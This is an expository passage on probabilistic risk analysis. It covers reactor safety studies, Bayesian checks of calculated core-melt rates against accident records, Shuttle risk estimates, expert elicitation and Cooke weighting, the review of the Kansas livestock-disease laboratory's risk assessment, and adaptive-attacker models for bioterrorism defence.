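It is reasonable to distinguish between ranking scenarios and estimating their total risk, because some errors affect the total much more than the ranking. If an analyst assumes every pump is twice as reliable as it is, the estimated risks of many scenarios fall together, and their order may hardly change. Omitting a scenario is more serious because it can distort both the ranking and the total.

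### NUREG-1150 adds fires and earthquakes

The NRC's next large study, *Severe Accident Risks*, or NUREG-1150, was published in final form in 1990. It covered five plants, including Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the two that Rasmussen's team had used to represent all American reactors. Panels of specialists supplied probability distributions for the least understood steps, such as how a containment would fail, and the analysts calculated the whole chain many times with different combinations of inputs. They could therefore estimate how uncertainty in the inputs affected the final risk, whereas Rasmussen's team had stated an error band for its risk curves without a full calculation.

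Outside review was also more thorough. After criticism of a first draft from 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised the study and published a second draft. In June 1989 the NRC set up a special committee to examine the study's methods and conclusions, because it intended to rely on them in its policy on severe accidents.

For Surry and Peach Bottom, the analysts calculated fires and earthquakes separately. The table gives core-melting accidents per million reactor-years.

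| Source of the accident | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and operators, WASH-1400 | 60 | 30 |
| Equipment and operators, NUREG-1150 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Fires, NUREG-1150 | 11 | 20 |
| Earthquakes, with EPRI's hazard estimates | 25 | 3.1 |
| Earthquakes, with Livermore's hazard estimates | 120 | 77 |

The figures for accidents that begin with equipment or operators fell at both plants. They probably fell by more than the table shows, because the later values are means and the earlier ones are medians. Plant changes, new procedures and better analysis all contributed. Peach Bottom's operators could now release steam from the containment to remove heat, which made one of the most important scenarios in the 1975 study much less likely. At Surry, operators could use the neighbouring reactor's water and pumping capacity.

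Some contributions rose because analysts had found new ways for an accident to develop. WASH-1400 had not modelled how the seals of the main cooling pumps can overheat and leak when a plant like Surry loses all power. Loss of all power became the largest contributor to Surry's core damage frequency apart from earthquakes. At Zion, in Illinois, one cooling system served both the pump seals and the emergency pumps, so its failure could cause a leak and disable the pumps needed to replace the lost water. This shared dependence accounted for most of Zion's core damage frequency of about one in 3,000 per year, which the owner's planned changes would reduce to roughly one in 16,000.

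Adding fires and earthquakes reversed much of the apparent improvement. Peach Bottom's total from all sources is between 28 and 102 accidents per million reactor-years, compared with 30 in WASH-1400 (1975). Surry's is between 76 and 171, compared with 60. Any increase arose because the earlier figures left out most of the risk from fires and earthquakes, not because the plants had become more dangerous.

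Most of the spread in these totals comes from a disagreement about how often strong earthquakes occur in the eastern United States. The analysts ran the same plant models with two sets of hazard estimates, one from EPRI and one from the Livermore laboratory. At Peach Bottom the results differ by a factor of 25, a gap that an error band for the equipment alone would not have shown.

### The later consequence analyses

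In 2012 the NRC published its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, again for Surry and Peach Bottom. The analysts selected scenarios with a frequency of at least one in a million per reactor-year, or one in ten million if the radioactive material would bypass the containment. Most were losses of power after a strong earthquake. The analysts simulated each scenario in detail, from the first hours of overheating to the evacuation of nearby towns, but did not produce a new estimate of total risk.

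The calculated releases were smaller and came later than those in earlier studies. Experiments since the 1970s had made it seem much less likely that a melting core would quickly burst the containment. If the containment holds for many hours, much of the radioactive material settles inside it and people have time to leave. The analysts put the risk of early deaths at essentially zero. The remaining risk was mainly from cancer, and it was very small for any one person living near the plant.

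These results are good evidence that older studies exaggerated the source term for the scenarios examined. They are weaker evidence about total risk, because a rare accident with a large, fast release could fall below the cutoff and still matter. Neither study gives much information about scenarios that its analysts considered impossible or could not model. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry's safety record, objects that plant risk studies assume ageing causes no damage, reactor vessels never fail and workers make fewer mistakes than the operating record shows.

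The four subjects that reviewers raised most often did not enter the calculations at the same time.

| Subject | WASH-1400 (1975) | NUREG-1150 (1990) | Consequence analyses (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | One type, added after Browns Ferry | Full calculation for two plants | Only as a possible cause of a selected scenario |
| Earthquakes | A brief estimate, then set aside | Full calculation for two plants | The cause of most selected scenarios |
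| Operator actions | Human errors included; little credit for improvising | More credit for written procedures; mistaken interventions mostly left out | Each accident simulated with and without emergency measures |
| Several reactors on one site | Each reactor treated alone | Each reactor treated alone | Each reactor treated alone |

None of the three studies covered accidents involving more than one reactor at a site, although Surry and Peach Bottom each have two reactors in operation. An earthquake that cuts the power to one reactor will probably cut it to the other. Neither reactor then has spare pumping capacity for the other, and the same emergency workers have to deal with two accidents.

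The calculation for the two generators also applies to two reactors. Suppose each has a core damage frequency of one in 20,000 per year. If their meltdowns are independent, the probability that both melt down in the same year is one in 400 million. If a tenth of meltdowns strike both, the probability is about one in 200,000, which is 2,000 times higher. In 2011, the year three reactors melted down at Fukushima, the NRC ordered a study of the whole Vogtle site in Georgia, including its two operating reactors and the spent fuel stored there.

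## Accident records as a check on calculated risk

WASH-1400 estimated a core damage frequency of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, there should have been about 0.76 core-melting accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years that the world's power reactors had run by the end of 2012, but there were at least three.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, cooling water escaped through a stuck valve. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted, though the containment held. In April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a test, and it exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators. Raju (2014) calculates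 in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that if each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

### Adding experience to a calculation

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year. The probability of *y* accidents in *E* reactor-years then follows the Poisson distribution:

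P(*y* | λ) = (λ*E*)ʸ e^(−λ*E*) / *y*!

Before looking at the record, an analyst can express a belief about λ as a gamma distribution, which is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ) and has a mean of *a*/*b*. Bayes' theorem multiplies this belief by the probability of the data. The powers of λ add up, and so do the exponents, which gives

λ^(*a*+*y*−1) e^(−(*b*+*E*)λ).

The result is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *y* in place of *a* and *b* + *E* in place of *b*. The updated estimate is its mean, (*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *E*).

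The analyst treats the calculation as a record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years and adds the real record to it. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, point out that *b* expresses how confident the analyst is. One accident in 20,000 reactor-years and ten in 200,000 give the same mean accident rate, but new data will change the second estimate much less.

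Raju counts six accidents at commercial reactors that melted a significant amount of fuel: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), and one at Greifswald in East Germany (1989). The total is eight if each Fukushima reactor is counted separately. The table gives the updated core damage frequency per reactor-year, starting from WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000.

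| Starting belief | Fukushima as one accident | Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: 10 accidents in 200,000 reactor-years | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Medium: 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Weak: 0.1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 2,100 |
| None: the record alone | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,900 |

The strength of the starting belief matters far more here than how Fukushima is counted. The medium belief is closest to what Rasmussen's team claimed. Its 90 percent range, from about one in 390,000 to one in 6,700, is somewhat wider than the team's factor of five either way. The strong belief gives the calculation 13 times as much weight as all the world's operating experience. That is hard to justify, because the study's reviewers thought its error bounds were too narrow.

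The formula averages a belief with a record even when the two strongly disagree, so it helps to check for a conflict first. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of six or more accidents by 2012 would be about one in 7,000. This is strong evidence that the one-in-20,000 estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, although WASH-1400 covered only American light-water reactors (those cooled by ordinary water).

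### What counts as an accident

Raju argues that the three Fukushima meltdowns must count as three, because all three reactors contribute their operating years to the total. This is right for the average number of melted cores per reactor-year. But the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three. Counting them separately overstates the amount of evidence, so an analyst who does so should widen the uncertainty.

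The choice of accident list makes a larger difference. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count only the three famous accidents and get one in 5,000. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count ten, including several at experimental reactors, and get about one in 1,500. Rose and Sweeting used lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher and got one in 3,704. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an authoritative public record of accidents.

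Even a correct accident rate is easy to misuse. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque describe a French newspaper article, published two months after Fukushima, that called a major accident in Europe within 30 years a certainty. Its two writers divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by 143 reactors and 30 years to get 1.22. That is the expected number of accidents, and under the Poisson formula the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.22), or about 70 percent.

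### Checks before and after Fukushima

Early checks had very little data. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) started with an estimate based on operating experience, including near misses, and then revised it by treating WASH-1400's estimate as an expert opinion. By 1981, EPRI and the Lewis group disagreed about WASH-1400's error bounds, and analysts were comparing the study's predictions with the operating record of light-water reactors.

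In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, Harold Lewis (1984) used an approximation of WASH-1400's result as his starting belief and took the record to contain no core melt, which lowered the mean estimate by a factor of two to four. Three Mile Island had happened five years earlier, but inspections had not yet established how much of its core had melted. With a starting belief of one accident (*a* = 1), adding that event would double the updated estimate, enough to cancel a twofold reduction.

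After Fukushima, Raju checked the core-melt frequencies that companies had published for reactors India had bought or planned to buy against the accident record. The published figure for the French EPR was one core-melting accident per 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju started with no preference among possible rates, counted Fukushima as one accident, and calculated a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ that the true rate is that low. When he assumed that safety improves exponentially with experience, the probability rose to only about 10⁻¹¹.

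The calculation refutes any claim that the reactors already built were as safe as that. It is less conclusive about a new design, because Raju assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. If the average rate was one in 1,900, even a 50-fold improvement would leave today's rate at about one in 24,000, which is 60 times the EPR figure. His assumption therefore nearly ruled out the companies' claims before he looked at the accidents.

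Escobar Rangel and Lévêque show how strongly such assumptions affect the answer. They fitted four models to the same ten accidents, counting Fukushima as one accident.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, record alone | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Constant rate, with NUREG-1150 as the starting belief | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 |
| Steady improvement over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
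| Recent years count for more than early ones | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 |

They prefer the last model because the same reactors operate for decades, so one year's accidents help predict the next year's. But with 433 reactors, a rate of one in 510 means nearly one meltdown a year worldwide, and no power reactor melted down in the decade after Fukushima. The model discounts old experience so quickly that one accident outweighs decades without one. In the steady-improvement model, half of the ten accidents happened before 1970, several of them at experimental reactors of kinds that nobody runs commercially today. Some of the model's estimated improvement may come from the disappearance of those reactors.

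Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the predicted and recorded accident rates to scenarios missing from the calculation. They argue that, of the three accidents, only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that analysts already knew. WASH-1400 had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and the risk analyses of the time did not cover the operators' actions at Chernobyl. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to WASH-1400's one in 20,000. They estimate that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk. The division between known and missing risks is rough because it rests on three accidents, and it depends on classifying a tsunami as large as Fukushima's as a known risk.

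### Different designs, countries and decades

The owner of a modern plant can object that the accident record does not apply to that plant. Chernobyl's reactor had no Western-style containment, the Saint-Laurent reactors were cooled by gas and moderated by graphite, and the accidents span more than forty years. The average risk across such different reactors may not match the risk of any one of them.

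Raju replies by using the rest of the world's record as the starting belief for a given country, adjusted by a factor for how much safer its plants are thought to be. This factor could come from comparing the numbers of minor incidents, which are common enough to count. In one example, he supposes that French reactors are twice as safe as others, so the 13,373 reactor-years run elsewhere count as 26,746. France's own 1,874, which included no large release of radioactivity, bring the total to 28,620. Five large releases in that time are still far too many to fit the EPR's claimed rate of one in 13 million reactor-years. French reactors would have to be nearly 6,000 times safer than the rest to bring the estimate down that far.

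The objection is therefore fair, but the owner still has to explain how a plant came to be thousands of times safer than its predecessors. A country's own clean record does not explain this. Indian officials cited several hundred reactor-years without a major accident as proof of safety. Raju calculates that if the true rate were one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, India would still have had about a two-in-three chance of having no accident in its 394 reactor-years.

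Improvement over time is also hard to establish. Rose and Sweeting found little or no effect of learning, depending on the database. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* reports that researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich studied more than 200 nuclear accidents, including many without a core melt. They found that accidents had become much less frequent, but thought disasters as large as Chernobyl or Fukushima were still more likely than not to happen once or twice a century.

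### Near misses

Meltdowns are too rare to provide much data, but failures that might have led to one are more common. In 1979, acting on the Lewis group's report, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program to look for such failures. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program's main purpose was to track the combined risk from all US plants, not to rate individual plants.

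Analysts take a real event at a nuclear plant, model the plant with the same equipment failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was out of order but no accident began, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

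In the hypothetical plant with two backup generators, both generators fail with probability 0.0037 after a loss of outside power, and in one case in ten the crew does not restore power in time. The conditional probability is therefore about one in 2,700. If one generator was already under repair, the probability rises to 0.03 × 0.1, or about one in 330. The event is then a significant precursor even if the other generator starts normally.

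Between 1969 and 2005 the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that 262 had an estimated risk above one in a million, 26 above one in 1,000 and three above one in ten. One of those three was the Browns Ferry fire. Rasmussen's team had estimated a one-in-300 chance that the fire would melt the core, so the programme's estimate was at least 30 times higher.

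*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The NRC found no overall trend during that decade and took this as a sign that its oversight works. The evidence for that is thin, because two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the decade's total precursor risk, and one more or one fewer such event would have changed the total considerably. Failures of emergency diesel generators also produced 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the programme's record.

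Precursor analysis is only partly independent of the calculations it helps to check. The near miss is a real event, but analysts use the same kind of plant model to estimate the probability that it would have led to a meltdown. If that model omits a shared cause of failure, the near miss will look less serious than it was.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first launch, in April 1981, so the agency had to decide it was safe enough without a flight record for the whole vehicle. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Each accident killed seven people. The Shuttle flew 135 times in all, so about one flight in 68 ended in the loss of the vehicle.

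*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, records estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly one in 100 and management at one in 100,000. Feynman observed that at management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

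Feynman also objected to officials using past flights as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several missions before a seal failure destroyed Challenger. In one case the damage had reached a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. NASA counted such a flight as a success, but the NRC's analysts would have treated it as a precursor to an accident.

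NASA later recalculated the risk of past flights using a full model of the Shuttle and three decades of experience. Benjamin and colleagues give a risk of one in 12 for the first flight, while a newspaper account on the spaceflight site collectSPACE gives one in nine for each of the first nine flights. By the end of the program, the Shuttle was about ten times safer, and the same kind of model put the risk at between one in 161 and one in 90.

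| Estimate of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew | Per flight |
|---|---|
| Management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| First flight, recalculated later | 1 in 12 |
| Last flights | about 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses, all flights | 2 in 135 |

The recalculated figures are also model results, produced with knowledge of how both accidents happened. Benjamin and colleagues removed that knowledge and estimated that a detailed analysis just before the Challenger accident would have found only about a fifth of the real risk. The programme's manager, John Shannon, said there had been "no way to know at the time".

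That is true of the particular causes, but there was rough evidence about the overall level of risk. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rocket flights had failed, about one in 24. Feynman preferred one in 50 for mature rockets, because many of the failures came from early design errors. But the Shuttle was new, so those early failures were relevant to it. It also had two boosters, and doubling one in 24 gives one in 12. NASA's later figure was the same. The exact match is a coincidence, since NASA's figure includes causes other than the boosters, but the estimate from the crude record was closer than the engineers' estimates. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, find that new launchers generally fail more often than predicted, because the risk models describe a mature vehicle.

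Successful flights did little to correct the error. At a risk of one in ten per flight, the Shuttle had about an 8 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the risk rose by about 80 percent at one point, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam and more debris struck the Shuttle. Models of reactor safety that assume risk falls smoothly with experience may be wrong in the same way.

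### Gross errors, fine differences and events with no record

If management's estimate of one in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The record therefore rules that estimate out. It cannot distinguish one in 50 from one in 100, because two losses would be unsurprising at either rate. Reactor records likewise provide strong evidence against an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 but little evidence against one that is wrong by a factor of two.

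For an accident that has never happened, the estimated risk depends mostly on the starting belief. Suppose two analysts estimate the rate of a kind of release worse than any so far. One starts from one release in a million reactor-years and the other from one in 10,000, a factor of 100 apart. After 15,247 reactor-years without such a release, the first estimate is still about one in a million and the second has fallen to one in 25,000, so they still differ by a factor of 40. A fleet of 433 reactors would have to run for another 2,200 years without such a release to bring the estimates within a factor of two.

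## Expert judgement about laboratory leaks, attacks and nuclear war

When analysts cannot use an accident record to correct a starting belief, they usually base that belief on the judgement of specialists, gathered through expert elicitation, as NUREG-1150 did for reactor containments. Researchers now do the same in risk models for AI systems.

### How a structured elicitation works

The organizers choose perhaps five to fifteen experts from different disciplines and employers, because people trained in the same place tend to share assumptions. They then break the question into smaller ones, because hardly anyone can say how likely a laboratory is to start an epidemic next year. A safety officer may know how often workers tear a glove, and a physician may know how often a mild infection goes unnoticed. The organizers combine the answers as a series of conditional probabilities.

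Experts give a range for each quantity, commonly a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile in one case out of 20 and above the 95th equally often. Many organizers ask for the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

The method of combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a leak at one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about one in 270, their median is one in 1,000, and their geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is about one in 2,200. The highest estimate dominates the ordinary average, while one very low estimate can pull down the geometric mean.

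In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's anonymous replies and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from swaying the rest. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described an early trial in which they had asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the final ones from 167 to 360, but nobody knows whether the final range was closer to the truth.

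Delphi does fairly well where researchers can check the answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 2001 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. But many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking specialists to judge an event that has never happened.

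### Weighting experts by measured accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts and giving the more accurate ones more weight. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers about ten test questions from the same field, to which the organizers know or will soon learn the answers. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into them in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the actual proportions are *s*, the mismatch is

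*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

If an expert is well calibrated and answers *N* questions, 2*NI* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

On ten questions, an expert with one true value outside their 90 percent ranges scores about 0.7. An expert with four outside, two on each side, scores about 0.1, and an expert with six outside scores about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. If the three experts' ranges are equally narrow and there is no cut-off, the first gets about 87 percent of the weight, the second 13 percent and the third almost none.

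Weights fitted to a set of test questions will fit those questions well, so a fair check is cross-validation, which sets the weights on some of the questions and tests them on the rest. Robert Clemen (2008) tried this on 14 studies, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine, which would happen about one time in five if neither were better. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) used 33 later studies and a different way of dividing the questions. Cooke's weights won in 26, which would happen by luck about one time in 1,500. Cooke was checking his own method, but the result is good evidence that it helps with questions like the test questions. It can't show that an expert who knows how often gloves tear also knows how an unprecedented outbreak would develop.

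### How often experts are surprised

Even physicists have been overconfident when reporting measurements of fundamental constants. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past values with later, more precise ones and found that the published error bars were consistently too narrow. For roughly one in ten measurements of the speed of light between 1875 and 1958, the later value fell outside the 98 percent range, when this should have happened for only one in 50.

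The recommended values, which specialists reach by weighing several measurements, had the same fault. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941 he changed it to 299,776, with the same margin. The modern value is 299,792, so the 1941 figure was off by four times its stated error and was less accurate than the one it replaced.

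In the 1990s, the Harvard physicist Alexander Shlyakhter studied the size of such surprises in physical measurements and in old forecasts of population and energy use. Large misses were far more common than a bell curve predicts, and their frequency fell off roughly exponentially. The forecasts did worse than the measurements. A miss of five standard errors happens about once in 1.7 million cases on a bell curve, but about once in 150 if the frequency falls as e^(−*x*), where *x* is the miss in standard errors. An analyst who assumes a bell curve can therefore greatly understate the chance of an extreme outcome, even with a sensible central estimate.

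### The Kansas livestock-disease laboratory

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to replace its ageing animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York, with the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas. Scientists there would work with the foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads quickly among cattle and pigs. The new site is on the mainland, beside a university's veterinary clinics and in a region that ships cattle all over the country. Congress withheld construction money until DHS had assessed the risk of an escape, and asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment.

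In its 2010 assessment, DHS called the risk extremely low compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere, but it had not estimated that second risk. It also had not added up its own figures over the life of the building. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) reports that those figures together implied a nearly 70 percent chance that an escape would cause an infection outside within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers thought the true risk could well be higher. For example, DHS had left out the daily washing of the animal pens, which would put far more virus into the air than it had assumed.

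In a revised assessment published in 2012, DHS considered 142 events that might release the virus and put their combined probability over 50 years at about 0.11 percent. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) confirms both figures. At a constant rate, the earlier estimate of 70 percent in 50 years corresponds to one escape in about 42 years, and 0.11 percent corresponds to one in 46,000 years. In the two years between the estimates, before the laboratory was built, the estimated rate fell by a factor of about 1,100.

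Part of the fall reflects a better design. The architects had completed 15 percent of the design in 2010 and 65 percent by 2012. The 2010 reviewers had objected to the lack of backup air filters. According to the Department of Homeland Security, the architects added full backup systems for exhaust air and waste, and strengthened the containment areas against tornadoes to a standard similar to the nuclear industry's. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning*, a chapter of the second review, found that the new plans dealt with the earlier design concerns.

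These improvements cannot account for most of the change. In one of the two scenarios behind the 70 percent, virus left on contaminated objects, and in the other it left in the airways of workers without respirators. Filters and stronger walls do little to stop either. DHS now assumed that everyone handling infected animals would wear a respirator, but the airway route had contributed only about half of the 70 percent. Removing it completely would halve the yearly rate, which still leaves a 45 percent chance of an escape in 50 years.

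Other inputs must account for most of the rest of the fall. The table separates changes to the building and its rules from assumptions the reviewers disputed.

| Basis of the 2012 estimate | Kind | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems and tornado-resistant containment | Design | Sound plans, though the risk calculation did not clearly reflect them |
| Respirators for all work with infected animals | Operating rule | Not the practice at foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere |
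| Human error several times rarer than among similar workers, on at least one route | Assumption | Little justification |
| Respirators fail 2.5 percent of the time | Assumption | Too optimistic for people doing heavy work with large animals |
| Spilled liquid holds 36,000 infectious units of virus per millilitre | Assumption | At least 100 times too low for the most common procedure |
| Failures are independent of one another | Assumption | Probably makes the total too low |

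The human-error rates did not appear to come from published studies or from experience in comparable laboratories. For its respirator failure rate, DHS cited a study of mask use in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The National Research Council gives that study's failure rate as about 75 percent in one passage, and in another describes DHS's figure as a tenth of a published rate of about 25 percent. DHS's figure, about 2.5 percent, was therefore 10 or 30 times lower than the published rate, depending on the passage.

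Such errors multiply when a risk estimate is the product of several inputs. Ron Trewyn, a vice president of Kansas State University, told KBIA, a public radio station, that the estimated risk was 0.008 percent excluding tornadoes and earthquakes. If that figure also covers 50 years, the estimated rate of escapes through everyday work had fallen about 15,000-fold. If three of the inputs behind the 0.008 percent were each ten times too low, the correct figure would be about 8 percent.

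DHS also combined its low, middle and high values by giving the 5th percentile a weight of 5 percent, the median 90 percent and the 95th percentile 5 percent, which the reviewers called inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. For a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 100, DHS's rule gives an average of 5.9. The true average is about 50, because rare values far above 100 contribute so much.

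Other errors overstated the risk. DHS now attributed most of the risk to earthquakes and tornadoes, although in 2010 both it and the reviewers had considered human error the most likely cause. For earthquakes, it used a measure of slow shaking that suits tall buildings, but the proposed laboratory was low. The reviewers thought this overstated the frequency of the hazard by a factor of perhaps 20. DHS also did not calculate how well the strengthened building would withstand an earthquake or a tornado. It therefore probably overestimated the largest part of the 0.11 percent and greatly underestimated the small part from everyday work.

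The 2010 figure is not reliable either. The reviewers noted that animal handlers elsewhere routinely go from infected rooms to uninfected ones the next day, after showering and changing clothes, without passing on the virus. If that is typical, DHS probably overestimated the airway route in 2010. However, the supporting experiments covered only a couple of strains.

The reviewers called the new estimate "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks. They also found that such tiny probabilities were out of keeping with most complex industrial systems. In its reply, DHS stressed that the reviewers had called the update a substantial improvement and the building plans sound. It said it would address their questions in later assessments.

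Very few laboratories are comparable, so their record is only a rough check on an estimated escape rate. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of the 2010 review, cites a 2007 British outbreak that began with a laboratory escape. If ten laboratories each had an escape once in 46,000 years, together they would have one about every 4,600 years. The British site had old, leaking drains, so comparing it with a new building is unfair. Still, one real escape is a strong reason not to use a rate that low without strong evidence that the new laboratory is different.

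### Why an attacker is not a random failure

Estimating the risk of a bioterrorist attack differs from estimating the risk of an accidental laboratory leak because terrorists look for the weak point in a defence. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of bioterrorism that ranked biological agents by the harm expected from each. It used an event tree that covered the choice of target and agent, the production and release of the agent, and the medical response. Specialists estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' choices, as reactor engineers estimate the probabilities that pumps and valves will fail.

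The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized the department's assessment for mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and for models far more detailed than the data could support. A deeper objection was that the department's event tree treated the terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. The reviewers wanted the analysis to produce those probabilities instead of taking them from experts.

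A terrorist may well change plans because a government has bought a vaccine, whereas a pump does not become more likely to fail because engineers have improved a valve. Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people and one with agent B 400, and experts put the probability that the attacker will choose A at 0.8. The government can afford either a vaccine that cuts deaths from A to 100, or better detection in hospitals that cuts deaths from both agents by 65 percent. The table gives the expected deaths per attack.

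| Defence | Choice probabilities stay fixed | Attacker sees the defence and picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 160 | 400 |
| Better detection | 308 | 350 |

The vaccine is clearly the better purchase if the probabilities are fixed, but detection is better against an attacker who adapts, because that attacker would respond to the vaccine by switching to B. The event tree therefore gives the wrong ranking of the options as well as the wrong number of deaths.

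The alternative is to model the attacker as a decision-maker with goals. In the simplest version, the analyst finds the attack that best serves those goals against each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm. If *H*(*d*, *a*) is the harm from attack *a* against defence *d*, and the attacker wants to cause as much harm as possible, the analyst chooses the *d* that minimizes the maximum of *H*(*d*, *a*) over all attacks. In a fuller game model, both sides can move several times, and each knows some things the other doesn't.

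Such models take a lot of work to build and are hard to check. If a government can adopt or reject each of twenty defensive measures, there are about a million combinations, and the analyst needs to find the attacker's best response to each. The analyst also has to know what the attacker wants. A group that seeks publicity or has experience with one agent may not choose the attack that kills the most people. The ranking also depends on how analysts measure harm. The National Academies noted that the 2006 results were based only on deaths, although DHS had separately assessed illness and economic loss.

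An attacker may also misunderstand the defence or never hear of it. In the example, the vaccine remains the better purchase if the chance that the attacker notices and adapts is below about 75 percent. Nobody has the data to calculate that chance, so experts must estimate it. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended event trees partly by arguing that experts can take the attacker's likely reactions into account when they give their probabilities, and that decision and game models can supply some of those probabilities.

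That argument holds only if the experts revise their answers for every defence under consideration. Analysts who use a game model have to do this. Neither method reliably estimates how often attacks will happen, but a simple game model can show whether a proposed defence would merely push the attacker towards another target or weapon.

### What judgement can support about nuclear war

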